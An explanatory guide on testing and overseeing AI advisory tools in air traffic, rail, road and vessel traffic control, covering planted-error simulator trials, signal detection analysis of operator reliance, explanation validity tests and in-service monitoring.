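EASA suggests an off switch where wrong outputs could distract the user. The controller has to know which functions it turns off. If one switch removes both the proposed turns and the conflict alerts, a controller who only wanted to stop bad advice also loses a safety net. Separate switches would avoid this. The display should keep showing which functions are off, because the next controller to take over the position may not have seen them turned off.

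### Keep the skill to work without it

When controllers accept an advisory, they don't have to solve the conflict themselves. UK controllers must work 14 hours a month at the position, but they could meet that requirement while accepting advice all month. Switching the advice off for one hour in ten would give a controller working the minimum only 1.4 hours of unaided work a month. Simulator sessions can provide more practice because an instructor can fit many conflicts into an hour and choose the awkward ones.

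Controllers should also use the simulator to practise with faulty advice. If a wrong advisory appears once every 20 shifts, a session with four of them exposes a controller to as many errors as 80 ordinary shifts. The faults should come without warning, because people who expect a fault check everything. EUROCONTROL and IATA found that regular simulator training with realistic, unannounced scenarios made pilots less likely to ignore TCAS orders. Some sessions should contain no faults, or controllers may learn to reject good advice. Controllers should also practise the whole response, from noticing the error to hearing the pilot read back a different instruction. At Überlingen, investigators found that the controller's wording did not match the urgency of the situation, and they recommended training in the phrases that work fastest.

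EASA's provisions ORG-07 and ORG-08 call for training and licensing that account for the peculiarities of AI, but leave the exercises to the organisation.

The system will eventually fail altogether, and the controller has to know when it does. BFU found that technicians in Zurich were working on the radar system that night, which left it in a fallback mode without the visual conflict alert. The controller did not know this, and the display did not show it. An audible alert sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the control room noticed it. BFU recommended that workstations indicate when the conflict alert is unavailable and that the audible alert continue until the controller acknowledges it.

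Under EASA's objectives on failure management, HF-31 to HF-34, the system should be similarly open. It should diagnose a failure, tell the user what it affects, propose a workaround, help carry that out and keep a log. Under HF-06, it should also distinguish between not working, working but producing inappropriate output, and working with unreliable input. Inappropriate output is the hardest of these to detect, since a model that could detect its own bad advice would probably not have given it. In its section on risk mitigation, EASA therefore suggests monitoring the output and falling back on a conventional system, which may need to be independent of the AI.

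Fallback can also change which recommendations are correct. Zurich had raised its minimum separation from 5 to 7 miles during the work. Under that rule, the 10-degree left turn, which gives 6.5 miles, would no longer be enough, so an advisory system still running would need the new limit immediately.

Traffic volume may be the hardest part of making override workable. If a provider uses the tool to raise a sector's limit from 15 aircraft to 20, the number of pairs that could conflict rises from 105 to 190, and one person has to watch them all when the tool fails. Controllers in neighbouring sectors would have to hold traffic back within minutes, and they need to rehearse this. Staffing needs the same caution. Zurich's management had for years tolerated one of the two night controllers going to rest when traffic was light. An AI assistant could make this practice look safe again until the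 assistant fails. EASA says that where a system replaces a person, the revised procedures should be at least as effective as two people checking each other.

### Solve first, then look

Some designs try to protect independent judgement by making people think before they see the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with 199 participants who changed the ingredients of meals with an AI's help. One design asked people to decide before seeing the AI's answer, one made them wait for the answer, and one showed it only on request. Together, the designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the answer and an explanation straight away. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and the benefit was greater for those who enjoy effortful thinking.

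Deciding before seeing the advisory also keeps controllers in practice, but it takes time. A controller who has already spent 20 seconds working out a solution cannot save any time by using the advisory. When the advisory is wrong, little time is lost, because the controller needed an alternative anyway. But nearly all advisories are right, and for those the 20 seconds is a delay. At 50 advisories a shift, this adds up to about 17 minutes.

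Operators who decide first may also reject more good advice. The experts in the ARTIMATION trial already tended to assume their own solution was better, and having just committed to a plan gives an operator another reason to defend it.

A quicker version would show the conflict at once and hold back the proposed turn for a few seconds, or ask the controller only to click on the aircraft they would move. In the running example, a 10-second delay still leaves 31 of the 41 spare seconds. A controller who uses the delay to look at the traffic around B may notice C before "left 10" appears. Providers could also require a full solution from the controller for one advisory in ten, chosen at random from those with time to spare, which would take less than two minutes a shift. The rule should not apply when the alternatives are about to run out, because a controller with 20 seconds left needs the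 advice immediately.

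## Test whether operators catch wrong advice

The European trials mostly measured how controllers respond to workable advice. To find out whether its own controllers will stop a bad turn, a team has to hide wrong advisories among correct ones in a simulator and count how many of the wrong ones the controllers act on. The hard parts are choosing the errors, making the comparison fair and collecting enough cases.

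### Find out how the system goes wrong

Errors that researchers invent may be easier to spot than those the system makes, so it helps to test the system alone first. Project Bluebird has done this with an exam for British trainee controllers. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) adapted the five-month basic course at NATS's training college. Developers can run about 30 practice exercises as often as they like, but the final exercises stay hidden from them.

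In the exam, a software agent controls simulated traffic in three hidden exercises of 30 minutes each. An instructor watches and grades the agent's safety, controlling, planning and coordination on a four-point scale, giving written reasons. A certified assessor then reads all the reports and marks each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The agent must be satisfactory in every competency to pass.

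Neither agent passed. In January 2025, the rule-based agent Hawk was unsatisfactory in all four competencies, and the optimising agent Falcon was satisfactory only in coordination. The developers revised Hawk in response to the written comments, and by August it was satisfactory in everything except safety.

Both agents failed on safety even though they never let two aircraft come too close. Assessors expect controllers to *ensure* separation, meaning their instructions must keep aircraft apart even if the wind changes, a pilot responds slowly or nobody gives another instruction. The comments on Hawk list one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation, none of which would appear in a count of losses of separation.

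Carvell and colleagues also checked whether instructors grade consistently. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some performed by agents and others by human trainees. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement from 0 to 1, was 0.64, which the researchers describe as strong agreement. Instructors agreed about as much when grading agents as when grading trainees. They still disagreed enough that a single instructor should not decide whether an advisory was wrong or a controller's response was good.

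The exam tests only the agent, without considering human factors or requiring a controller to catch the agent's mistakes. But the assessors' reports list errors the system really makes, and that list is needed for the next stage.

### Choose the errors and plant them

The definition of a wrong advisory should be clear enough that two evaluators would classify an advisory the same way. One workable definition is that an advisory is harmful if following it, with no further instruction, would fail to ensure separation or would take an aircraft into airspace it must avoid. Inefficient but safe advice, such as a long detour, belongs in a separate category, because mixing the two would hide how often controllers accept harmful advice, which is the most important result.

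The running example provides four harmful errors to plant.

| Planted fault | What the system displays | Result if the controller relies on it | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft C is missing from the data | "Turn B left 10 degrees" | B passes 0.9 miles from C | C on the radar display |
| A's position is 7.5 miles behind the true one | "Turn B right 5 degrees" | B passes 1.1 miles from A | A measuring tool that uses a different data source |
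| The system still uses a 5-mile minimum when fallback rules require 7 | "Turn B left 10 degrees" | B passes 6.5 miles from A | A notice that the fallback rules apply |
| A pilot climbs past the assigned level | Nothing | Nobody resolves the conflict | The aircraft's height on the radar display |

The last error tests whether controllers notice a missing advisory, so the team should count it separately from wrong turns.

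The team should introduce each fault through the system's data or settings and let the real software produce both the advice and the explanation. If a researcher writes a wrong turn instruction and a reason for it, the wording may hint at the error in a way that the software's own explanation would not.

Some of the wrong advisories should match mistakes that controllers would probably make themselves, since controllers rarely question advice they agree with. The team can find these mistakes by recording how other controllers handle the same traffic unaided.

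The simulator has to be accurate enough that correct advisories stay correct. Carvell and colleagues accepted position errors of up to 2.5 miles in their copy of the college's exercises, because instructors thought such errors were unlikely to change which aircraft were in conflict. The average horizontal error was about a quarter of a mile or less. But "left 10" clears the 5-mile limit by only 1.5 miles, so a 2.5-mile error could turn it into an unplanned wrong advisory. The team should therefore recalculate the distances from the tracks the simulated aircraft actually flew.

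A realistic error rate is the hardest condition to meet. If one advisory in 1,000 is wrong, collecting 100 wrong ones takes 100,000 advisories, or 2,000 shifts at 50 a shift. Planting errors in one advisory out of ten makes the trial practical but makes controllers more suspicious, so they will probably catch more errors than they would at work. Researchers can partly correct for this by giving each controller a long run of correct advice before the first wrong advisory and reporting the responses to that one separately. Controllers should know that the tool can be wrong, as they would at work, but not how often or when.

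A hundred wrong advisories also need varied traffic, or controllers will start to recognise the pattern. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes how Project Bluebird uses a language model to create traffic on request, such as two aircraft in trail with a third crossing their path. This could save a lot of work, but the model places aircraft on a grid with points 20 miles apart, so someone would probably have to position an aircraft like C, 10 miles from B, by hand. Keane and colleagues also want controllers to check the more complicated scenarios.

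### Compare three conditions

Each controller should work without advice, with advice alone, and with advice plus an explanation. The runs without advice show how often controllers make the same mistake unaided. For example, if they turn B towards C in 5 of 100 unaided runs and in 40 of 100 runs with advice alone, the advice probably caused about 35 of those errors. If adding an explanation reduces the errors from 40 to 30, it has helped, but controllers would still be safer in that situation without the tool.

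The display without an explanation should still show the miss distance and be one that a sensible supplier might sell. Otherwise the trial compares a good display with an artificially poor one. The traffic should be equally difficult in all three conditions, and controllers should work through the conditions in different orders. The team can reuse a conflict by rotating the map and renaming the route points, as the MUFASA researchers did.

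A harmful advisory counts as caught if the controller rejects or corrects it before the pilot receives the instruction. But a controller who rejects "left 10" because they prefer to move A has avoided C by luck. To find out, the team can replay the recording after the session and ask why the controller rejected the advice. Asking during the run would reveal that the advice was wrong.

Whether the controller responded in time matters more than the average response time. A controller who rejects "left 10" after 80 seconds has caught the error but missed the 67-second deadline for a 20-degree turn, so the aircraft now needs a sharper turn or a climb. The team can measure workload by combining the controllers' own ratings with a count of the tasks they dropped or delayed, such as radio calls answered late.

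The traffic outcome covers what happened afterwards, including the smallest distance between aircraft and whether the controller ensured separation. Some controllers will accept the turn, notice C a minute later and turn B back. They missed that the advisory was wrong but prevented the harm, and the results should show both. Instructors who grade the outcome should watch only the traffic, so they don't know which display the controller had.

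Trust questionnaires, situation-awareness probes and eye tracking can help explain why operators catch or miss wrong advice, but they can't replace measuring how often operators catch it. A trust questionnaire is most useful when compared with behaviour. If controllers trust the tool more with explanations but also accept more wrong advisories, the explanations have made the tool more dangerous.

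A situation-awareness probe tests whether a controller knows what the traffic is doing. The researcher pauses the simulation, blanks the screen and asks, for instance, which aircraft is closest to aircraft B on its west side. A controller who can't place aircraft C didn't know enough to object to the recommended turn. The controller can also learn from the question where to look next, so probes should come after the last planted error or in separate runs.

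Eye tracking shows whether the controller looked at C and for how long. A more prominent marker might help if most controllers who accepted the turn never looked at C, but it probably won't if they looked and accepted the turn anyway. A glance at C doesn't prove that the controller checked the advice, because people can look at contradictory information without taking it in.

### Separate better judgement from greater willingness to accept

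Suppose 25 controllers each receive 40 advisories with each display, and four of the 40 are wrong. Across all the controllers, each display gives 900 right advisories and 100 wrong ones. The results below are invented.

| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advisories rejected | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Right advisories rejected | 90 of 900 | 27 of 900 |
| All advisories accepted | 85% | 93% |
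| Correct decisions | 87% | 91% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| Criterion (*c*) | 0.51 | 1.07 |

With the explanation, controllers accepted 60 wrong advisories instead of 40. A supplier could still truthfully report that the explanation raised acceptance from 85% to 93% and correct decisions from 87% to 91%.

Signal detection theory separates two possible reasons for this change. It assumes that every advisory raises some suspicion in the controller, that wrong advisories raise more on average, and that the controller rejects an advisory when suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong and for right advisories, so it measures how well the controller tells them apart. The criterion is the threshold, so a controller with a higher criterion needs more suspicion before rejecting any advisory.

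Let *H* be the share of wrong advisories that controllers reject and *F* the share of right ones. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

With advice alone, *z*(0.60) is 0.25 and *z*(0.10) is −1.28, which gives a sensitivity of 1.53 and a criterion of 0.51. With the explanation, *z*(0.40) is −0.25 and *z*(0.03) is −1.88, which gives a sensitivity of 1.63 and a criterion of 1.07. The explanation made controllers much more willing to accept advice but hardly any better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

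If the explanation had only made controllers more accepting, without changing their sensitivity, the same drop in rejections of right advice would have left them rejecting about 36% of the wrong advisories. They rejected 40%, so greater sensitivity accounts for about 4 percentage points. Even that gain may be chance, because in a trial of this size the difference in sensitivity has a margin of error of about ±0.4, four times the difference itself. The shift in the criterion is far too large to be chance.

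Greater willingness to accept advice can do more good than harm. With the explanation, controllers accepted 63 more right advisories and 20 more wrong ones, which is a net benefit if accepting a wrong advisory is less than about three times as bad as rejecting a right one. Accepting a wrong advisory is clearly much worse than that when the turn could bring two airliners together. If only one advisory in 1,000 were wrong and controllers accepted right and wrong advisories at the same rates, the threshold would be about 350 instead of three. The organisation should decide how bad each error is before it sees the results, because afterwards someone will be tempted to choose the figure that favours the tool.

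The method assumes that suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, which nobody can check from four numbers. It also fails for individual controllers with so few cases, because a controller who rejects none of the four wrong advisories has an *H* of zero, and *z*(0) is minus infinity. The team can pool the controllers' results, as here, or ask a statistician to fit a model that allows for differences between them.

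### Work out how many trials are enough

Controllers who catch every planted error may just have been lucky. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *m* for which that chance is 5%:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This formula gives the 26% figure for ten trials without a miss, and 5% for 60. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the team would need 299 trials without a miss. For larger samples, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer as the formula. One miss in 60 trials raises the bound from 5% to about 8%, so a requirement such as "controllers must miss no more than 5%" needs a planned number of trials and a rule for what happens after a miss.

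These bounds assume that the controller in each trial is picked at random from everyone who will use the tool. Suppose one controller in ten never looks west before turning an aircraft left, and so always misses C. If 60 different controllers each face the error once, the test will almost certainly include at least one who has this habit. If five controllers each face it 12 times, there is a 59% chance that none of them has the habit. The team could then report 60 catches out of 60 and a miss rate below 5%, when the real rate is at least 10%.

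A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *k* is the number of trials per controller and *ρ* is how similar one controller's results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. In the invented trial, each controller faced four wrong advisories with each display. If *ρ* is 0.3, the 100 decisions per display carry about as much information as 53 independent ones. Repeated trials are also less realistic, because a controller who has just caught one planted error will look harder for the next. The 25 responses to the first wrong advisory are therefore the most realistic, but even a perfect score on them would leave an upper bound of 11% on the miss rate.

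Comparing two displays also takes many cases. If controllers catch 60% of wrong advisories with one display and 40% with the other, the team needs about 97 independent wrong advisories per display for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Having each controller use both displays can reduce that number, but detecting smaller differences takes far more cases. A trial with a dozen controllers can therefore show that an explanation works very badly, but not which of two reasonable explanations is better.

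### Test the explanation itself

EASA's objective EXP-17 requires the explanation to be valid. The trial results don't establish this, because a controller may catch an error even when the explanation is false.

Keane and colleagues address this question in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a main claim to smaller claims and the evidence for them. Their main claim is that Project Bluebird's digital twin, a simulation of British airspace built from operational data, is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses. One of the smaller claims is that AI agents "can explain their plans with sufficient accuracy and fidelity". For this claim, experts judge whether the aircraft marked on the display are the ones they would consider relevant. Keane and colleagues describe the case as a map of the evidence they still need, and do not yet claim to have assured the twin.

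They expect the experts who assess the agents' planning to provide evidence of validity. That seems too optimistic, because an expert would probably approve of "passes behind A" every time, even when it comes from the model that turns northbound aircraft left by default.

Changing the stated cause is a better test of an explanation. Keane and colleagues suggest explanations that state the smallest change that would have led to a different decision, such as that the agent would not have turned an aircraft if the other one had been 1,000 feet higher. An evaluator can raise the other aircraft 1,000 feet and rerun the case. If the agent still orders the turn, the explanation was false.

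The team can automate tests of the explanations across hundreds of cases. For each explanation, a program changes the stated cause and records whether the advice changes, then changes something the explanation didn't mention and checks that the advice stays the same. Suppose the advice changes in 150 of 200 cases when the program removes the stated cause. An engineer should check whether another cause was enough to produce the same advice in the other 50 before calling those explanations false. The altered traffic also has to be realistic. Deleting a storm but leaving a line of aircraft flying around it creates a situation that may be absent from the model's training data.

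When a separate program generates the explanations, the team can run an even simpler check by replacing the trained model with an untrained one. If the explanations look the same, they can't depend on anything the model learned.

Another test is whether controllers can predict the system's next output. They study explained advisories, then see new traffic and write down what they think the system will advise. But they can score well just by writing down what they would do themselves. If the system agrees with a controller in 40 of 50 cases, that strategy scores 80% without any understanding of the system. The informative cases are the ten in which the system and the controller would differ, especially those where the system would be wrong. A controller who can predict these knows when to be suspicious, but the planted-error trial is still needed to test whether they remember to be suspicious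 at a busy position.

### Fit the results into an approval process

Because there are no human-factors rules for controllers' equipment, EASA refers applicants to existing methods, including SESAR's human performance assessment process. *Effectiveness of the application of the Human Performance Assessment Process* (Biede and Pelchen-Medwed, 2017) describes its four steps. A team makes sure it understands the proposed concept, works out how the concept would affect the people involved, tests and improves it, and then reports the findings.

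The second step produces a list of "arguments", or claims that the team has to prove. They cover people's roles, their interaction with the system, teamwork, and the transition to the new way of working, including training and staffing. Each argument breaks down into more specific ones, each with suggested activities and the evidence that would satisfy it. One of these is that people can achieve their tasks under normal, abnormal and degraded conditions. For an advisory tool, the team could require evidence that controllers reject a stated share of harmful advisories before the last acceptable alternative expires. The planted-error trial then becomes one of the activities in the assessment plan.

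The process works only if projects use it properly. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report* (2015) says that many early projects thought planning to measure workload was enough to address human performance. Relying on workload would be particularly serious here, because controllers who stop checking advice will report a lower workload. The report estimates that the share of projects with a suitable assessment rose from about 10% to nearly 80% during the programme, and attributes most of the rise to direct coaching and stricter reviews. Biede and Pelchen-Medwed, who counted areas of work instead of projects, found that 13 of the 21 that should have used the process did so. The reasons for not using it included a shortage of specialists and the difficulty of bringing an outsider into a project already under way. A purchaser can avoid both problems by naming the human-factors specialist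 in the contract and involving them before the supplier finalises the display.

### Keep checking after the system enters service

A trial covers a few hundred situations at most, and both the traffic and the controllers' habits will change after it ends. EASA's objective EXP-09 requires a way to record and retrieve the data needed to explain afterwards how the system behaved and how people interacted with it.

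EASA intends the recordings to help the organisation that runs the control room monitor whether people are using the system safely, the applicant check whether it still performs as expected, and accident investigators reconstruct what happened. Recording should start automatically and continue for as long as the system operates. It should capture the inputs and outputs in order, along with any warning that the system was outside its intended conditions or that its output was uncertain. EASA adds that investigations may also require voice communications or images of the workstation. For an advisory tool, the log should also include the explanation exactly as the controller saw it, the time and type of the controller's response, and the instruction the pilot received.

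Even a complete log of the system's inputs will not show that C was missing, because the log will contain the same two aircraft and the same reasonable turn. To find the omission, the organisation has to compare the log with a separate radar recording. A program can do this for every advisory by simulating the advised turn against all the recorded traffic and listing the turns that would have been harmful. The organisation then knows how many advisories were wrong and what share of the wrong ones controllers accepted. A centre that handles 500 advisories a day, with one in 1,000 wrong, would collect about 180 wrong ones in a year. That is more than the invented trial had for each display, and they occur at a realistic rate.

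Many organisations will monitor the override rate instead, because it is easy to calculate. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a hypothetical case study based on Project Bluebird, describes a supervised trial in live London airspace in which a controller decides on every recommendation. A dedicated safety officer oversees the trial, which records every recommendation and response. The suggested safeguards include automatic protective action if measures such as the override rate cross a threshold. The case study also proposes measuring response times with and without explanations. These times would be hard to interpret alone, because controllers also respond faster when they stop checking.

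The override rate is a poor measure of how often the system is wrong. If controllers reject 10% of right advisories and 60% of wrong ones, and one advisory in 1,000 is wrong, they will override about 1,005 of every 10,000. If the system deteriorates until three in 1,000 are wrong, they will override about 1,015, a difference nobody would notice on a monthly chart even though the number of wrong advisories has tripled.

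A low override rate is also ambiguous because it could mean that the advice is good and suits the controllers, or that they have stopped checking it. An alarm triggered only by frequent overrides will detect a tool that controllers distrust, but not one that they trust too much. Acceptance time is ambiguous too, since a controller who accepts within two seconds may not have checked the advice, or may already have planned the same turn.

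Repeating part of the planted-error trial in the simulator can help separate these possibilities. Suppose the override rate falls from 10% to 3% over the first six months. If controllers still reject about 60 of 100 planted errors, they have probably learned to recognise good advice, or the advice has improved. If they now reject only 40, the organisation should treat the falling override rate as a warning and review the display, training and workload before letting the tool handle more traffic.

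## Apply the method in rail, road and vessel traffic control

Train dispatchers, road operators and vessel traffic officers also have to judge advice without seeing everything it is based on. They differ from air traffic controllers in how long they have to decide, who carries out the decision and how much harm a mistake can do. The times in the table are rough, and each control room should replace them with its own.

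| Operator | Example of advice | Time to decide | Who carries it out | Likely cost of accepting wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic controller | Turn B left 10 degrees | About a minute | The pilot, who normally has to comply | Two aircraft come too close |
| Train dispatcher | Let a late express overtake | A few minutes, sometimes hours | A signaller | Delay that spreads to other trains |
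| Road operator | Close a lane, or change a signal plan | Under a minute for a stopped car; hours for a football match | Thousands of drivers | A crash, or a little time lost by each driver |
| Vessel traffic officer | Advise a ship to give way | About ten minutes | The ship's master, who may decline | A misunderstanding, and at worst a collision |

### Rail: bad advice mainly costs time

On busy German lines, a dispatcher oversees a long stretch of railway and decides which train goes first. A signaller, who covers a smaller area, then operates the signals and switches. DB InfraGO, the infrastructure manager, gives some dispatchers an advisory tool called ADA-PMB. According to Railway Gazette International's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to support train dispatchers*, the company first piloted the tool on the Berlin S-Bahn in 2020 and was using it in four regions by November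 2025.

*DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes a program that recommends changing the order of trains or moving a train to another track or line. The program takes a snapshot of the trains, their delays and any closed tracks. It then has 60 seconds to search for the plan with the least total delay at customer stops, taking train priorities into account. It often looks only 20 minutes ahead. It uses a plan only if it can prove that the plan is within 10% of the best possible. For example, if a plan has 100 minutes of delay, the program must have proved that no plan in the model could have less than 90.

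The proof covers only what the model includes, and ADA-PMB does not check whether two services need the same crew or vehicles. Suppose it recommends holding a local train for 4 minutes so that an express can overtake and save 6, an apparent net gain of 2 minutes. But the local train's driver is due to take out another service, which now leaves 3 minutes late and delays a further train by 3 minutes. The delays total 10 minutes, against the 6 saved. The missing crew link plays the same role as aircraft C. The explanation "saves 2 minutes overall" would accurately report the model's result but support the wrong decision. A better explanation would add "crews not checked".

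Wrongly accepting an AI recommendation rarely risks a train collision, because the interlocking, which connects signals and switches, prevents a signaller from setting conflicting routes. Hannah Richta of DB InfraGO told Railway Gazette International that dispatchers and signallers can never authorise an unsafe movement. But they lose some of this protection if the equipment fails and staff have to authorise movements by voice. The interlocking also doesn't prevent a dispatcher from holding a crowded train in a hot tunnel.

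Knock-on delays are hard to foresee, so dispatchers can't check this kind of advice as easily as a controller checks a miss distance. They need to know which trains would gain time, which would lose it, and what would happen if they did nothing. They also need to know how far the calculation extends, since a plan that clears one area within 20 minutes may cause problems in the next.

ADA-PMB displays the time left to carry out each recommendation, but in a separate window. The dispatcher has to find the trains on the main display, judge the advice and telephone the signaller. If this takes 2 minutes per recommendation, ten recommendations fill the 20-minute horizon. Zieger and Richta report that dispatchers leave recommendations unused because of this procedure, especially when there are many conflicts. A manager who saw only the low acceptance rate might blame distrust and add longer explanations,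 which would make the problem worse.

DB InfraGO planned to move the recommendations onto the main screen by December 2026 and later to replace most of the telephone calls. The signaller would then receive each recommendation the dispatcher accepted and could still reject it. This would add a second check if the signaller doesn't assume the dispatcher has already checked everything. On some lines, one person does both jobs, so no second person would check the recommendation.

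The company ruled out a system based purely on machine learning because it has to treat all train companies equally and could not easily show why such a system gave one train priority over another. The company mostly needs development explainability here, since the regulator checks for bias towards the company's own group. ADA-PMB still uses machine learning to suggest where the optimiser might search, but the optimiser can search elsewhere.

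### What rail trials have measured

*Real Time Intelligence* (2026), a set of posters from the research project FP1 MOTIONAL, summarizes trials by several European railways. In Sweden, four dispatchers each worked through two simulated two-hour disruptions, one with a decision support tool and one without. The researchers report better performance and less workload in managing orders with the tool. Even if all four did better with it, chance alone would produce that result about 6% of the time.

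The Dutch infrastructure manager ProRail ran a larger simulation with 28 people in seven teams, each with a train driver, two traffic controllers and a network controller. The trial connected the traffic management system to trains that largely drive themselves under a driver's supervision. Workload rose for the traffic and network controllers. The researchers attribute this to mismatched procedures and limited decision support.

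In two simulated case studies in France, an optimiser cut average delay by 50 to 60% compared with keeping to the original plan. Dispatchers change the plan during a disruption, so a purchaser can't infer from this result how much the optimiser would add to dispatchers' own decisions.

The Austrian railway ÖBB has a prototype that acts unless the dispatcher vetoes it. When the dispatcher selects a conflict on the map, the prototype shows its details and a countdown to automatic resolution. The dispatcher can switch to manual mode, which pauses the automation, and then compare alternatives. In simulation, the software resolved conflicts involving up to 79 trains in under 10 seconds, against a requirement of 120 seconds.

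A veto is easier to justify here than for an aircraft turn, because the interlocking still checks the movement and an unanswered recommendation leaves trains waiting. But dispatchers can't easily undo some decisions. Once the local train has left the last station with a passing track, the express may be stuck behind it for half an hour. The countdown should end before that point and leave the dispatcher enough time to intervene.

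None of these summaries reports how many wrong recommendations operators accepted. Broader reviews also find little evidence from rail. In *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025) analysed 25 recent studies in depth, two of which concerned railways. They conclude that rail lags behind the electricity and nuclear industries in involving operators.

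Some rail tools give advice about staff instead of trains. *Explainable real-time predictive analytics on employee workload in digital railway control rooms* (Sobrie, Verschelde and Roets, 2024) describes a model that predicts and explains workload at Infrabel, the Belgian infrastructure company. A supervisor who accepts a forecast that is too low could leave a dispatcher with too little time to check other advice.

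### What AI4REALNET adds

AI4REALNET is a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, running from October 2023 to March 2027. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) reports the project's comparison of the three fields, in which rail and air traffic decisions were the most alike.

In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025), the air traffic task is dividing and merging sectors. Supervisors do this one or two hours ahead, or within minutes if something unexpected happens. Rail has a similar range, from minutes in an emergency to a few hours for smaller adjustments. We can infer little from this similarity about a controller who has 67 seconds to reject a turn.

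Mussi and colleagues also describe a "Last Time To Decide" for power grids. It is the deadline minus the time needed to act. If the express reaches the last passing track in 9 minutes, and calling the signaller and setting the route take 3, the dispatcher has 6 minutes to decide. A rail display could count down to that moment.

Six minutes is enough time to compare alternatives. Leyli-abadi and colleagues point to GridOptions, a tool in a power grid control room that presents evidence for and against several options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. They argue that this reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. For the overtaking decision, a similar tool could show "express gains 6 minutes, local loses 4, crews not checked" beside the option of keeping the present order. The idea seems well suited to rail, as long as the options don't all omit the same crew link.

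CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's report on its work to September 2025, lists 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios. It includes plans to measure workload and trust, but no results from dispatchers. In *Governed negotiation for human-centric disruption-aware railway dispatching in flatland*, Ließner, Renold and colleagues (2026) describe a method that lets dispatchers inspect the reasons for local decisions and adjust the rules within fixed limits. It resolved all five simulated disruptions, while the baseline ended in deadlock each time. They tested it without users, real signalling or timetable constraints.

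### Road: many alerts and thousands of drivers

Transport for Greater Manchester, an English transport authority, tried traffic management tools from the European project TANGENT. The trial covered busy corridors and events such as football matches and concerts. TANGENT's *Assessment of the testing results in the Case Study of Greater Manchester* reports that the trial helped the authority assess the benefits of sharing data and coordinating different kinds of transport. The authority sees potential for adding the tools to its existing systems.

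Those are benefits to an organisation, and they don't show how well its operators catch bad advice. The following points about road operators are based on the nature of their task, not on trials with them.

Operators have hours to compare options when they plan for a football match, but not when a car stops on a motorway. Suppose that each day a control room's 500 detectors give one false alert each, and 25 vehicles break down. About 95% of the alerts would be false, and an alert would arrive roughly every three minutes. Spending 30 seconds checking each one would take more than four hours of staff time a day.

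A camera picture is probably the best explanation for such an alert, because the operator can see whether there is a car in the lane without learning anything about the model. A chart of the pixels that most influenced the model would take longer to read and be weaker evidence that a car is there. But in fog the operator may see no more than the detector did, so the display needs a second source of evidence, such as traffic speed.

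False alerts may do more harm in road traffic control than they did among American air traffic controllers, who were usually already watching the aircraft. A road operator can't watch 500 places at once, so an alert may be the first sign of trouble, and if the operator ignores it, a stopped car stays in the lane.

A poor signal plan or speed limit may delay each driver too little for anyone to notice or complain, even when the total delay is large. If a signal plan adds 20 seconds to the journeys of 6,000 drivers an hour, they lose a total of 33 hours for every hour it runs. The operator therefore needs a forecast of journey times before accepting the plan and a comparison with measured times afterwards. The comparison can catch errors that no explanation would reveal, such as a plan based on a road that has since closed.

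Lowering a speed limit from 70 to 50 miles an hour over 3 miles adds about a minute to each journey. Failing to lower it could let fast traffic run into the back of a queue. When the evidence is unclear, an unnecessary reduction is the less harmful mistake, unless it happens too often. Drivers who keep slowing down for an empty road may stop obeying the signs.

Drivers also receive very little of the explanation. They have two seconds to read a sign and, unlike a pilot reading back an instruction, can't question it. The message "Queue ahead" gives them a reason they can soon check. If the system can't tell a queue from a faulty sensor, the operator should find out which it is before displaying that message.

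### Vessels: advice that someone else must act on

Officers in a vessel traffic centre often inform and advise ships without giving detailed steering orders. The master decides what the ship does, and may know about an engine fault or see a fishing boat that is missing from the officer's display. The officer therefore has to understand the advice well enough to explain it to the master by radio.

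A smaller, slower version of the conflict between aircraft A and B illustrates the difficulty. Ship A is heading east, 4 nautical miles from the point where the tracks cross. Ship B is heading north, 4.2 nautical miles from the same point. Both are travelling at 12 knots in open water. In 20.5 minutes they will pass 0.14 nautical miles (about 260 metres) apart.

A system based only on passing distance might advise B to turn left 30 degrees, which would make the ships pass 1.6 miles apart. But B is on A's right, so the international collision regulations require A to give way and normally require B to hold its course. A's master will probably turn right to pass behind B, and a 30-degree turn would make the distance 1.4 miles. If both ships turn at once, they will pass 0.14 miles apart, the same as if neither had turned.

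The miss distance is useful evidence for an air traffic controller, but a vessel traffic officer also needs to know which ship should give way and what the other master intends to do. A useful message to ship A might be: "Ship B crossing from your starboard side, closest approach 0.1 miles in 20 minutes." The master can check each part of that message from the bridge, unlike "The system recommends a turn."

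The master usually has time to ask a question. A's 30-degree turn still gives half a mile of clearance if the ship starts it within about 12 minutes, and several of those minutes should remain after the radio call and the ship's slow response. If the system marks B's position as old but the officer leaves that out when relaying the advice, the master hears advice that sounds confident, without the warning. The suggested wording should therefore include any doubt that could change the decision.

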